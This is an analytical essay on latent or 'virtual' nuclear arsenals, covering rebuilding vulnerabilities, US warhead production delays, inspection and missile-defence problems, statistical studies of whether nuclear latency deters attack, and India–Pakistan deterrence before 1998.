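To stop a missile submarine on patrol, an enemy has to find it and sink it. Ford contrasts this with a dormant version of the weapon, with the warhead in pieces, the missile in storage and the submarine tied up at a pier. Before the owner can use it, crews must reassemble the warhead, restore the missile, join the two, load the submarine and sail it to its patrol area. Ford calls these steps, and the transport links and command posts that connect them, "showstopper" targets because an attack on any one of them can stop the rest.

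Suppose that rebuilding depends on six kinds of site, and that it fails if the owner loses every site of any one kind. Suppose also that an attacker has the same chance of destroying each site, and that the outcomes are independent. The table gives the chance that the attack prevents rebuilding.

| Chance of destroying each site | One site of each kind | Two sites of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 6% |
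| 30% | 88% | 43% |

These percentages are values of s in the earlier calculation of when a first strike is worthwhile. At 88 per cent, even a government there that thought waiting was fairly safe would be tempted to strike. A second site of each kind cuts the figure by about half, to 43 per cent, but a frightened government could still be tempted. The owner would also have to build and guard twelve sites instead of six.

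The American weapons complex shrank from fifteen sites in 1980 to eight by 2005, and most of them are neither hardened nor heavily defended. Weapons experts told Ford that even a simple conventional attack on Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, would immediately cripple the complex. This vulnerability matters less while the United States has deployed weapons it can retaliate with.

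In a paper that Ford quotes, Drell and Jeanloz argue that tunnelling technology is now good enough for states to protect their capacity to rebuild weapons by keeping it "hardened, buried, and distributed" in deep bunkers. Ford replies that the whole system has to survive, and that components sealed in separate caverns are useless if the state cannot bring them together, mount them on missiles and send orders to the crews.

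Ford's reply seems right about ports, roads and communications, which are hard to bury. A state could avoid some transport by putting an entire production line inside one mountain, but an attacker could then concentrate on the entrances and power supply. Eliason and Lynch note in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that American bombs and cruise missiles severely damaged Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, even though Iran had put enrichment plants underground.

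Blair, the supporter of de-alerting, thought some part of a virtual arsenal would have to survive even a nuclear first strike that came without warning. Ford suggests that few countries could afford this level of protection, which might limit the "wildfire" proliferation that Roberts feared. Poorer countries would also be left with capacities that a rich rival could destroy.

### Losing the skill to build

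Schell was right that nobody can erase the basic knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, but Ford points out that this knowledge has many levels. One American expert, speaking to Ford, compared the difference to that between rebuilding an F-22 from scratch and rebuilding a biplane. Engineers in the 1940s built working bombs with crude instruments, but those bombs were large, inefficient and unsuited to modern missiles. A compact missile warhead requires skills that people can lose within a working lifetime.

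The best-known example of lost skill involves Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Its nature is secret, though press accounts suggest it is a very light solid that fills space between the weapon's two stages. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains American warheads, began planning in 2000 to refurbish the W76 and discovered that nobody could make Fogbank any more. Few records of the 1980s process existed, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

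The weapons complex developed a new process for making Fogbank that met modern safety rules, but the product was not quite equivalent to the original. By 2007, when the refurbishment was due to begin, the problem had become a crisis. Fogbank from the new process passed certification in 2008, although the scientists did not at first know what had fixed it. They later learned that the old process had accidentally added an impurity that improved the material, and that the new Fogbank had been too pure. Technicians now add the impurity on purpose. Better records might not have prevented the trouble, because the original makers had apparently not known that the impurity mattered.

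Plutonium pits, the cores of warheads' first stages, have caused a longer and more expensive problem. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made them, closed in 1989 because of contamination, partway through a production run for the W88 missile warhead. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it needed new pits to replace those its scientists removed from the stockpile for examination. Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory, delivered its first new pit in 2003. The pit was slightly weaker because Los Alamos had cast the metal, whereas Rocky Flats had wrought it. It did not pass the NNSA's quality review until 2007. One expert told Ford, "We could do it after ten years, but it was really hard."

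The United States is still trying to restore large-scale production of plutonium pits. An earlier plan, reported by Defense Daily, was to make at least 80 pits a year by about 2036, with at least 30 from Los Alamos and the rest from a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The new plant will not open before 2035, according to SRS Watch's *GAO* (2026), a campaign group's summary of an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

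In May 2026 the head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, told senators that the Savannah River plutonium plant's timeline and budget were unacceptable and that "$20 billion is not an acceptable number" (Salem, 2026, *Morning Briefing*). By then the agency's budget request contained a provisional figure of $25 billion for the project, according to Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*. Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility* reports that on 15 October the Department of Energy approved an official budget and schedule for the main building, which let full construction begin. The budget for that building alone is $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

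GAO found that, as of April 2026, the NNSA still had no estimate of the lifetime cost of pit production that met GAO's standards. The NNSA also had not produced the single master schedule for its plutonium work that GAO had requested in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

The NNSA's uranium work is also late. GAO reports that a new uranium plant in Tennessee will cost $10.35 billion, nearly $4 billion more than planned, and will reach full operation in 2034, eight years late. Until then, the NNSA will keep using a building from 1945. GAO also found that combined delays across all the NNSA's major projects under construction grew from nine years in 2023 to thirty by June 2025.

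In a grave crisis, the United States might build weapons faster than these figures imply. Much of the delay comes from modern safety rules and weak contractors, and a president might waive some of the rules. But the RAND scheme would require hundreds of weapons within months. At 80 pits a year, the United States would need twelve and a half years to make pits for one thousand weapons.

A disarmed state could avoid that delay by storing finished pits. Whether this would work for decades depends partly on how fast plutonium ages, which is also at issue in the current American debate. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that elite scientists say does not exist. If they are right that old pits will last, a virtual arsenal could do without a large pit factory. But its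 owner would still have the most important part of every weapon, and a cheating state could hide some pits before disarming.

The US weapons complex can work quickly when it has had recent practice. It finished the first B61-13, a new version of an old bomb, in May 2025, almost a year early and less than two years after the Pentagon announced the programme. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Neue US-Atombombe*, Sandia National Laboratories explained that the design and production methods largely followed those of the B61-12, made just before it. NNSA (2026) announced in September that its Tennessee plant had finished the bomb's canned subassemblies, which contain parts of the second stage, seven months early. A disarmed state could not keep its workers in practice this way because it could not make bombs.

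A state with a dormant arsenal could train its weapons workers on models. The NNSA is building a training centre at Savannah River where workers will practise pit production without nuclear material, as Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* reports. Weapon designers told Ford, however, that people learn the craft by practising it alongside someone experienced. Even in the late 1990s, when the United States had thousands of warheads, 34 per cent of the scientists and engineers in its weapons complex were over fifty, compared with 20 per cent nationally. Ford doubts that market economies could keep attracting first-rate people to a weapons complex that produces no weapons, though a dictatorship might order them to stay.

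Some disarmament supporters would welcome the loss of these skills, because the nuclear powers might then disarm completely by accident. Ford replies that these countries would not all lose the skills at the same rate. Russia routinely remanufactures its warheads, so it can probably make far more pits a year than the United States. Mazarr considers such long-term differences easy to manage, since a gap of a few hundred weapons would not allow either side a successful first strike. But a country with a problem like Fogbank might produce nothing for months or years, and its rival would have a monopoly until production resumed.

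The most practical remedy is a simpler weapon. Before disarming, a state could design a warhead that inexperienced workers could assemble quickly, and plan to build more advanced ones later. The simple warhead should be enough to threaten cities, but destroying a rival's buried factories would require more accurate missiles and more specialised warheads, which are harder to rebuild. New designs might need testing before abolition, so preparing to disarm could begin with developing new weapons.

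### Reserve warheads and the responsive base

In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a policy called "lead and hedge". The United States would lead by reducing its deployed weapons, and hedge by storing many of the warheads it removed, along with enough missiles and aircraft to carry them. The reserve protected the country against a technical fault in one type of warhead and worsening relations with Russia or another power.

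The Bush and Obama plans to shrink this reserve depended on working factories. Bush's officials said in 2008 that they would need the reserve until they had a "responsive" infrastructure, able to design and make warheads as needed. Obama's officials said in 2010 that they could shrink it as they restored the factories.

The United States has kept its reserve warheads partly because its weapons factories are behind schedule. Boyd (2014), in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, compared reserve warheads with a responsive infrastructure and expected nuclear weapons to keep losing importance in American policy, barring a "significant global upheaval". Since then, Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons in its war against Ukraine, and China has begun an unprecedented expansion of its nuclear forces.

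New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 on each side but did not limit warheads in storage. The United States can now legally return its reserve warheads to missiles and bombers, which would be much quicker than making new ones. This makes the reserve more valuable and gives Washington less reason to give it up in favor of factories that could make new warheads. Even without the treaty, a new weapon does not necessarily enlarge the arsenal. The Pentagon said in 2023 that it would make one fewer B61-12 for each B61-13.

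American practice therefore supports Mazarr's version of a virtual arsenal better than Schell's. For three decades the United States has treated stored warheads as a partial substitute for deployed ones. It has also planned to substitute factories for stored warheads, but it has not yet built the factories.

Factories would not necessarily be cheap either. After President George H. W. Bush cut the arsenal in 1991, warhead production fell by about half, but the cost of the weapons complex hardly changed because most of that cost was fixed. Governments may also lose interest in a capacity they never use. The United States was supposed to be able to resume nuclear testing in Nevada within two years of an order, but Ford reports that for a long time this readiness was more theoretical than real.

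### What inspectors would have to tell apart

A rebuilding plan needs regular drills, partly for safety. Blair warned that crews without recent practice in joining warheads to missiles would make more mistakes. In 2007 an American bomber flew across the country carrying cruise missiles that its crew did not know were nuclear-armed. Air Force investigators blamed the error on a declining focus on nuclear work since 1991. Crews in a disarmed country might have had no nuclear weapons to handle for decades.

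A drill for rebuilding weapons looks much like the start of rebuilding them. If ten countries each held four drills a year, and inspectors mistook one drill in twenty for the real thing, they would raise two false alarms a year. If a real attempt to rebuild occurred once every twenty years, and inspectors always detected it, there would be forty false alarms for each true one. Governments might learn to ignore the alarms, or a false one might start a race to rebuild. Announcing drills in advance would reduce the confusion, but a violator could then use an announced drill as cover.

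Much else that a treaty allowed would be ambiguous. Aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear weapons can also carry conventional ones, and non-nuclear parts made in advance are easy to store almost anywhere. A government would also have good reason to keep its weapon designers, because they are the most likely to recognise a rival's secret programme. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* similarly proposed in 1946 that an international Authority study atomic explosives so that it would know of dangerous discoveries first. If each country employs its own experts, however, those who watch for violations by others could also help their own government commit them.

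Inspection also conflicts with survivability. Inspectors need to know where each country's plants and stores are, and an attacker could use that information to choose targets. But a state that hides its plants to protect them looks as if it is cheating. Mazarr acknowledged that the two aims "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure anyone could resolve the conflict. Ford describes how it could get worse over time, as states that distrust the inspections would prepare more elaborately to rebuild, making inspection harder and giving other states more reason to prepare too.

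Inspectors would have particular trouble finding a hidden cache if a state had set it aside before disarming. In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, Ford fears that his colleagues may be underestimating this danger from countries that already have nuclear weapons. If the first inventory omitted the cache, inspectors might do their work perfectly for years and find that everything matched a false starting figure.

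The problem is easier with a lone latent state that has joined the NPT. Making weapon components or practising their assembly would violate the treaty, so inspectors do not have to distinguish lawful preparation for a bomb from unlawful preparation, though they can still miss a secret site.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers little help with these problems. Ford explains that it has no inspection system because the relevant equipment is so common and has so many peaceful uses. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because fissile material is scarce and requires special plants to produce. But they would lose some of that advantage if a virtual arsenal arrangement let states keep fissile material ready for weapons.

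The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The United States could tolerate weak enforcement partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons would not have that protection against nuclear cheating. The historian Philip Zelikow worried that a state might threaten to use biological weapons to stop another from rebuilding its nuclear ones.

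### Missile defence

Missile defences could make up for some failures of inspection. A violator would probably start with a few untested weapons, and Schell thought a large, fully tested defence could blunt an attack with them. Keith Payne, a defence strategist, added that defences could protect the plants other countries needed to rebuild their arsenals. The Bush administration argued in 2007 that defences would make cheating less attractive and give other governments more time to respond.

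But the violator could have defences too. The forces other countries rebuilt in response would also be small at first, and a defence that stopped most of them would weaken the threat of retaliation. Some analysts therefore think an abolition treaty would have to ban missile defences.

We can add this effect to the earlier formula, in which a violator's monopoly lasts d + r − v weeks. In the original example, the other powers noticed the violation after three weeks, and each side needed eight weeks to build a usable force. Now suppose a force able to get through missile defences takes eight weeks longer to build.

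| Who has missile defences | Violator's building time, v | Others' building time, r | Length of monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Only the other powers | 16 weeks | 8 weeks | None; they finish 5 weeks earlier |
| Only the violator | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Both | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | 3 weeks |

Missile defences help most when only the law-abiding powers have them, but a treaty's drafters cannot know which country will violate it. If every country has defences, a violator's nuclear monopoly lasts as long as it would if none did, and each country needs larger dormant factories to build the larger force required to overcome the others' defences. Müller suggests a treaty could limit each country's defences so that the other countries' combined missiles could still overwhelm them.

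Agreement would be difficult because countries start from very different positions. The United States is pursuing Golden Dome, a planned missile defence for the whole country. Eliason and Lynch think it could temporarily endanger China's and Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Any worry it causes them while they have large arsenals would be far greater if they had to retaliate with a few dozen hastily rebuilt weapons.

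Missile defences can also run out of interceptors. According to Defense Daily, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, a period that includes its war with Iran. Schelling expected a race to rebuild nuclear weapons to begin during a conventional war, and by then a country might already have used many of the interceptors it was relying on to gain time.

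## What the statistical studies find

About thirty countries have at some time had the ability to make fissile material but no nuclear weapon. Political scientists can therefore ask whether these countries were attacked less often than comparable countries without that ability. They have to compare rates because no deterrent works every time. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina tried to take the Falklands from Britain in 1982, even though both defenders had nuclear weapons.

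### Which countries count as latent

Researchers used to measure latency by general signs of industrial capacity, such as steel output, electricity supply and the number of chemists. On one such index, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score in 2001, though none of them could make fissile material. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) instead listed every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find, requiring at least two independent sources for each. They counted 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann has since extended the list to about 250 sites in 33 countries and checked part of it against a declassified CIA survey from the 1970s.

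In their main test, Fuhrmann and Tkach treated an unarmed country as latent in any year when it had at least one such plant running, whatever the plant's size. About 40 per cent of the plants on the list are laboratories, so Yugoslavia, which separated a few grams of plutonium, counts as latent just as Japan does. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret. A plant that rivals don't know about cannot deter them, and a tiny one may not worry them. Including such plants probably makes latency look like a weaker deterrent than it is.

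### Are latent states attacked less often?

Michael Horowitz examined the link between nuclear power and militarized conflict in a 2013 book chapter. Fuhrmann and Tkach cite him among the scholars who thought latency might deter attacks, and they tested the idea with their new list.

They looked at every pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2000. Each pair appears twice a year, once with each country as the possible attacker, such as Iraq against Iran and Iran against Iraq. For each entry, they recorded whether the possible attacker started a militarized dispute by being the first to threaten or use force. They then added latency to an existing statistical model that adjusts for other influences on conflict, including distance, rivalry and type of government.

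Fuhrmann and Tkach found that a latent target was nearly 40 per cent less likely to face a new dispute than a target without latency, when everything else in their model was at its average. The difference was statistically significant, so chance alone would seldom produce one so large. It remained significant when they accounted separately for active weapons programmes, which had no detectable effect on a country's risk of becoming a target. Latent states also seemed 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but this result disappeared once the model included weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings "far from definitive".

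A 40 per cent reduction is large, but the risk it reduces is very small. Models of this kind predict a chance of roughly 1.5 in 10,000 that one country will start a dispute with another in a given year, for an average pair. At that rate, a country facing 150 others can expect them to start 2.25 disputes with it a century, and a 40 per cent reduction leaves 1.35. A country with a hostile neighbour runs a much higher risk and would gain far more from the same percentage reduction. But the 40 per cent figure is an average over all pairs, most of which have no quarrel, so it is weak evidence that the reduction would be the same for enemies.

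Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), writing that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They studied violent disputes and found no significant link between latency and being attacked. Latent states were more likely to face American economic sanctions, and no more likely to get their way when they made demands. They therefore expected latency to harm Iran more than it helped, and thought this should calm fears that the 2015 nuclear agreement would make Iran more powerful.

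The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A finding of "no significant link" means that the data cannot rule out an effect of zero, but it does not show that the effect is zero. If a researcher estimates that latency cuts attacks by 10 per cent, with a margin of error of 30 percentage points either way, the true figure could be anything from a cut of 40 per cent to an increase of 20 per cent. Violent disputes are rarer than disputes in general, so estimates based on them tend to have wider margins of error. The sanctions are harder to explain away, since they are a drawback that a study of military disputes would not measure.

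Later researchers have also disagreed. Some studied individual countries year by year, up to 2004, instead of pairs of countries. They found that latency made no difference to how often other countries targeted a state, but that latent states started more disputes. Others used pairs of countries, up to 2000, and again found that latent states were targeted less, even when they compared each pair only with itself at different times. Because the result depends on which reasonable method researchers use, it is not a secure basis for policy.

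In *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), Sobek, Foster and Robison studied countries with nuclear weapons programmes between 1945 and 2001. They found that the closer such a country got to a bomb, the greater its risk of being attacked. They explain this by arguing that a completed programme would weaken the country's opponents, who therefore have a reason to settle old disputes by force before it is finished, and enough time to do so.

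This finding is compatible with latency having a deterrent effect. The Netherlands has enriched uranium for decades without showing serious interest in a bomb, so Fuhrmann and Tkach count it as latent, but it has no weapons programme for Sobek and his colleagues to track. Latency might protect countries like the Netherlands, while pursuing a bomb endangers countries like Iraq.

### Separating restraint from a race for the bomb

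Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, tests this possibility by treating restrained programmes separately from those racing to build weapons. He examines four outcomes: fatal military disputes, international crises, the similarity of countries' foreign policies, and deployments of American troops. He counts only fatal disputes, which excludes the airspace violations and empty threats that he does not expect latency to deter.

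He uses a design-based approach, which sets up the comparison to resemble an experiment as closely as history allows. For foreign policy, he measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, and how that similarity changed after one rival acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He used matching and weighting to make the comparison group as similar as possible, then compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

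Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals score 50 for similarity before one opens an enrichment plant and 58 afterwards. A comparable pair with no new plant goes from 60 to 63 over the same years. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second pair's rise of 3 from the first pair's rise of 8, which leaves an improvement of 5 points, or 10 per cent of the original score. Comparing only the later scores, 58 and 63, would make latency appear to drive rivals apart. The method removes the effect of anything that differs between the pairs but stays constant, such as geography or an old grievance.

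| Type of programme | Change in foreign policy similarity between rivals |
|---|---|
| Restrained | 8 to 12 per cent closer, for at least the first six years |
| Racing for a bomb | 10 to 32 per cent further apart |

Fuhrmann reported these ranges of estimates in a December 2024 lecture, without margins of error. The difference in direction between the two rows matters more than the exact sizes, because his theory predicts it and earlier studies could not have detected it.

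He reports only the direction of the other results, not their size. Restrained latent states experienced fewer international crises. Those that were also American allies had more American troops on their soil after a short delay. States racing for the bomb got far less reliable protection from conflict and crises, and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

The method still assumes that, without the new plant, both groups of rivals would have changed by the same amount. This could easily be false, because a new government might open up the economy, buy nuclear technology and make peace with its neighbours in the same few years. Fuhrmann's calculation would then attribute to the plant an improvement that the government would have made anyway. Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, which seldom include a leader's private plans.

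Similarity in UN votes is also difficult to interpret, because it can rise when the rival moves towards the latent state or when the latent state moves towards its rival, and only the first is influence. A state trying to show that its nuclear programme is harmless might well soften its foreign policy too, which would also raise the similarity score. Henry Kissinger predicted that Iran's nuclear capacity would lead its neighbours to realign towards Tehran, but a rising score would not by itself show that they had.

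Classifying programmes as restrained or racing also requires judgement, and rivals may disagree with the classification. Fuhrmann gives the example of Israel, where some officials have read Iran's intentions differently from Benjamin Netanyahu. A single code cannot capture such differences within one government. Fuhrmann began the project expecting to rely mainly on statistics, but now treats them as secondary to his case studies.

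Ten of those cases concern whether leaders believed that latency worked. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 claimed that latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. In 1987 the newspaper El País reported that Spanish officials considered their nuclear capacity a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. These cases are good evidence that governments valued latency, but weaker evidence that it deterred anyone. The opinions of possible attackers would be more informative, because the officials were describing their own country's power and had reasons to think well of an expensive programme.

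### Do rivals arm in response?

Fuhrmann finds that latent states can deter rivals from building nuclear weapons if they restrain their own programmes, but that unrestrained programmes lead to arms races. This fits the earlier point that a state's threat to match a rival's bomb works only while that state has held off building its own.

Argentina and Brazil illustrate both the finding and the difficulty of proving it. Each had enrichment or reprocessing plants and reason to worry about the other, and neither built a bomb. But they also set up a joint agency to inspect each other's civil nuclear plants. Fear of provoking a neighbour may have encouraged them to accept inspections, or better relations may have made both the inspections and the restraint possible. If better relations came first, latency explains little of the restraint.

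Fuhrmann also expects latency to help limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because it gives threatened countries an option short of building a bomb. He thinks more of them would have built one if latency had no political value. That is plausible, and it would help explain why only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. However, the plants that give a country latency also reduce the time its government would need to build a bomb if it later changed its mind, and ten of the 31 countries on the original list did build one.

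### Attacks on nuclear plants

Latency backfires most clearly when it leads another country to attack the nuclear plants. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000, including plans that governments dropped as well as attacks they carried out. They found that a government was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged widely. All three predictors concern how threatening the programme's owner seems.

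Some of the actual attacks took place during wars that had other causes. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded, and did little damage. The American-led coalition bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 during the war over Kuwait. Israel's raid on 7 June 1981, by contrast, was a separate operation to destroy Osirak. Israel bombed a site in Syria for a similar reason in 2007, after the period Fuhrmann and Kreps studied.

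Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 shows how hard it is to fit these events into the statistics. Fuhrmann and Tkach's list does not count reactors towards latency, because a reactor cannot separate the plutonium it produces. Iraq had also bought a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant from Italy, which alarmed American officials. Whether the raid counts as an attack on a latent state may therefore depend on whether that plant was working at the time, although Israel's fear of an Iraqi bomb would have been the same either way.

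The raid also makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a race to build a bomb can provoke an attack, but being attacked can also lead a hesitant government to start racing. Fuhrmann says Iraq was undoubtedly trying very hard to build a bomb from at least 1981 to 1991. The period he is surest about begins in the year of the raid, which fits the claim by Iraq's programme chief that the raid gave the enrichment effort its chance. If a study uses one label for a programme's whole life, it may count racing as the cause of an attack that happened before the racing began.

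Scholars disagree about how much these strikes matter. Some argue that the attackers would have struck their enemies even without a nuclear programme, and that the raids did not lead to wider wars. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes the political scientist John Mueller's view that nuclear proliferation has had "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible, consequences". Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that earlier fighting is important gives the sceptics some support. But Israel had many quarrels with Iraq in 1981 and chose to bomb a reactor, so the nuclear programme at least determined the target and the timing.

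A count of all disputes can also hide the danger, because it gives a raid that destroys a reactor the same weight as a brief show of force at sea. If latency prevented ten minor incidents but caused one major attack, the count would make latency look like a successful deterrent.

### Why the studies disagree

The conditions that lead a country to acquire latency can also affect how often it is attacked. A government with dangerous neighbours has more reason to want a nuclear option, and those neighbours are likely to attack it more often whether or not it has one. This can make latency seem to provoke attacks. But some countries with enrichment plants are wealthy American allies that few governments would attack in any case, which can make latency seem to deter attacks.

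Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to benefit from latency. All three also have an American security guarantee. Few similar countries have only an enrichment plant or only a guarantee, so it is hard to estimate statistically how much each contributes to the absence of attacks.

Successful deterrence is also difficult to observe. If a government plans an attack but drops the idea for fear of a future bomb, the data contain a zero, just as they do for two distant countries that never had anything to fight about. Restricting the comparison to rivals, as Fuhrmann does for foreign policy, removes many of the meaningless zeros, but researchers still cannot tell which of the remaining ones represent abandoned attacks, or why those attacks were abandoned.

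Mixing restrained and racing programmes can produce almost any result. Suppose that states without latency face a 2 per cent chance of attack each year, and that for a latent state, restraint lowers this to 1 per cent and racing for a bomb raises it to 4 per cent. Only the mix of programmes changes from row to row in the table.

| Share of latent states that show restraint | Average chance of attack | What a study of all latent states would find |
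|---|---|---|
| Four in five | 1.6% | Latency cuts attacks by 20 per cent |
| Two in three | 2.0% | Latency has no effect |
| One in two | 2.5% | Latency raises attacks by 25 per cent |

Three careful researchers could thus reach different conclusions from the same history because they chose different years or definitions of latency. Fuhrmann's newer work is more useful than the earlier studies mainly because it avoids this problem, but it relies on his judgement about which programmes were restrained.

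The number of latent countries is also small, at about thirty. A dataset of country pairs may have hundreds of thousands of entries, but in a world of 150 states, one latent country appears as a possible target in 149 entries every year. Those entries are not independent tests, because they all depend on that country's decision to build a plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach allowed for repeated observations of the same pair, but not for this wider overlap, so their result may be less certain than it appears. Splitting the latent countries by restraint, alliance and the seriousness of the dispute leaves very few in each group.

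Atwell and Logan (2026) report in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that studies of finished nuclear weapons have also given mixed results, and argue that researchers overlooked indirect conflict. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Researchers on latency may be overlooking indirect conflict too. A rival that is afraid to attack a latent state openly could turn to sabotage or support its enemies, and a dataset of open disputes would not count this as conflict.

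The main estimates don't cover the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants since 2025, because Fuhrmann and Tkach's conflict data end in 2000 and Fuhrmann's foreign policy data end in 2010. Fuhrmann returned to the subject in August 2026 and kept the same three conditions for success. Adding the Iranian case would be a useful test of those conditions, provided that researchers agreed how to classify Iran's programme without basing the classification on the attacks.

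### Why these results do not test a disarmed world

Fuhrmann thinks his findings give some reason to believe that countries could still practise nuclear deterrence if everyone dismantled their weapons, though he accepts that his book cannot settle whether such a world would be safer. The statistics only weakly support even this cautious claim about deterrence.

At least one country has had nuclear weapons in every year since 1945, so the studies have no variation from which to estimate the effect of nuclear-armed states existing. All the latent countries in the data existed alongside armed powers that protected some of them, threatened others and punished several for getting too close to a bomb. The data therefore include no case of disarmed great powers monitoring one another's factories, and no case of the race to rebuild nuclear arsenals that Schelling feared.

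The direction of the error is also unclear. In a disarmed world, the first country to rebuild would have a monopoly, so governments would fear provoking a rival into building a bomb much more than a government that already has hundreds does now. This fear could strengthen deterrence, but it would also give governments a much stronger reason to destroy a rival's plants before they produced anything. States with far less to lose have already carried out such attacks.

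Fuhrmann doubts that latency can replace finished weapons as protection against a fast invasion. He says a country facing an attack like the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 would probably need to be within days of having a bomb. Few of the plants on his list would have brought their owners that close.

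## India and Pakistan before the 1998 tests

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until May 1998. Pakistan started later and worked in secret. From about 1987 each country could probably have made a crude bomb, each suspected that the other could, and neither admitted to having one. They came close to war in 1987 and again in 1990. No other pair of rivals has come so near to deterring each other with unassembled weapons, though other countries had large nuclear arsenals at the time and one nuclear power, China, shared a border with India.

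### What each country could do

The fullest account is Chari, Cheema and Cohen's *Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia* (2003), for which they interviewed almost every available participant in the 1990 crisis. They report that Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, froze the weapons programme after the 1974 test because foreign governments reacted with such hostility. In Pakistan, most politicians and generals came to favour the bomb after 1971, when a civil war and an Indian invasion split their country in two. Chari and colleagues judge that both countries could produce a crude device by 1987 but put off building weapons for several years.

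India's nuclear capability in 1990 is still unclear because well-placed people contradict each other. K. Subrahmanyam, a former official close to the programme, wrote that India's first nuclear deterrent came into existence early that year. He was also a source for George Perkovich's history of the programme, which says that India prepared at least two dozen weapons for quick assembly between 1988 and 1990. But B. G. Deshmukh, one of the most senior civil servants of the time, wrote that the armed forces had orders to plan as if India had no nuclear weapons, and the people Chari and colleagues interviewed agreed with him. Another official told the journalist Raj Chengappa that India could have "tightened the bolts" on a bomb but was far from ready to deliver it.

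The evidence on Pakistan is thinner. General Aslam Beg, the army chief in 1990, later said that Pakistan had made only thirty weapons in ten years and that India had sixty or seventy by 1989. He must have known the true Pakistani figure, but he was the leading advocate of the view that Pakistan's bomb had repeatedly deterred India, so his numbers are not reliable.

| Date | Event or capability | Strength of the evidence |
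|---|---|---|
| 1974 | India explodes a device | Documented |
| 1987 | Both can make a crude device | Inferred by researchers and foreign governments |
| 1988–90 | India prepares two dozen weapons for quick assembly | Claimed by insiders, denied by others |
| July 1989 | Pakistan stops making weapons-grade material under American pressure, then resumes after the 1990 crisis | Reported by researchers |
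| Spring 1990 | Pakistan assembles at least one weapon | Alleged in the press, disputed |
| July 1990 | Pakistan practises delivering a bomb by aircraft | One Pakistani account, unconfirmed |
| 1993 | Both can assemble weapons at short notice | Stated publicly by the CIA's director |
| May 1998 | Both carry out nuclear tests | Documented |

The CIA director, James Woolsey, told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1993) that India and Pakistan "could, on short notice, assemble nuclear weapons". He also thought their arms race was perhaps the most likely cause of a future nuclear war. That same year, in a remark quoted by Ford, he said that weapons only days from assembly differed very little from assembled ones.

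Woolsey was right in the sense that an enemy could not safely ignore unassembled weapons. A war between India and Pakistan would probably have lasted more than a few days, so either side could have finished a bomb before it ended. The distinction between assembled and unassembled weapons mattered more to the owners. *India and Pakistan's nuclear arms race* cites American officials who said that both sides feared an accidental nuclear detonation and would assemble their weapons only when absolutely necessary. Keeping the parts separate made peacetime safer, but a government would then have to take the new and dangerous step of assembling them just as a crisis was getting worse.

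### Non-weaponized, recessed and opaque deterrence

Perkovich called the arrangement between India and Pakistan non-weaponized deterrence, meaning deterrence from the capacity to build nuclear weapons quickly. According to Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993), he thought the two countries could negotiate a detailed, verifiable settlement on this basis.

*Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (2023) explains that the Indian strategist Jasjit Singh preferred the term recessed deterrence, which Ashley Tellis developed in 2001. In peacetime, a country with a recessed deterrent keeps its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft and leaves the weapons partly or wholly unassembled. It would need time and much preparation before it could launch a weapon.

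Devin Hagerty, an American political scientist, put more weight on opacity, or how little each side knew about the other's weapons. He argued that this uncertainty deterred both sides. If Indian planners could not tell how many bombs Pakistan had, where it kept them or how soon it could use them, they could not be confident of destroying every bomb in a first strike.

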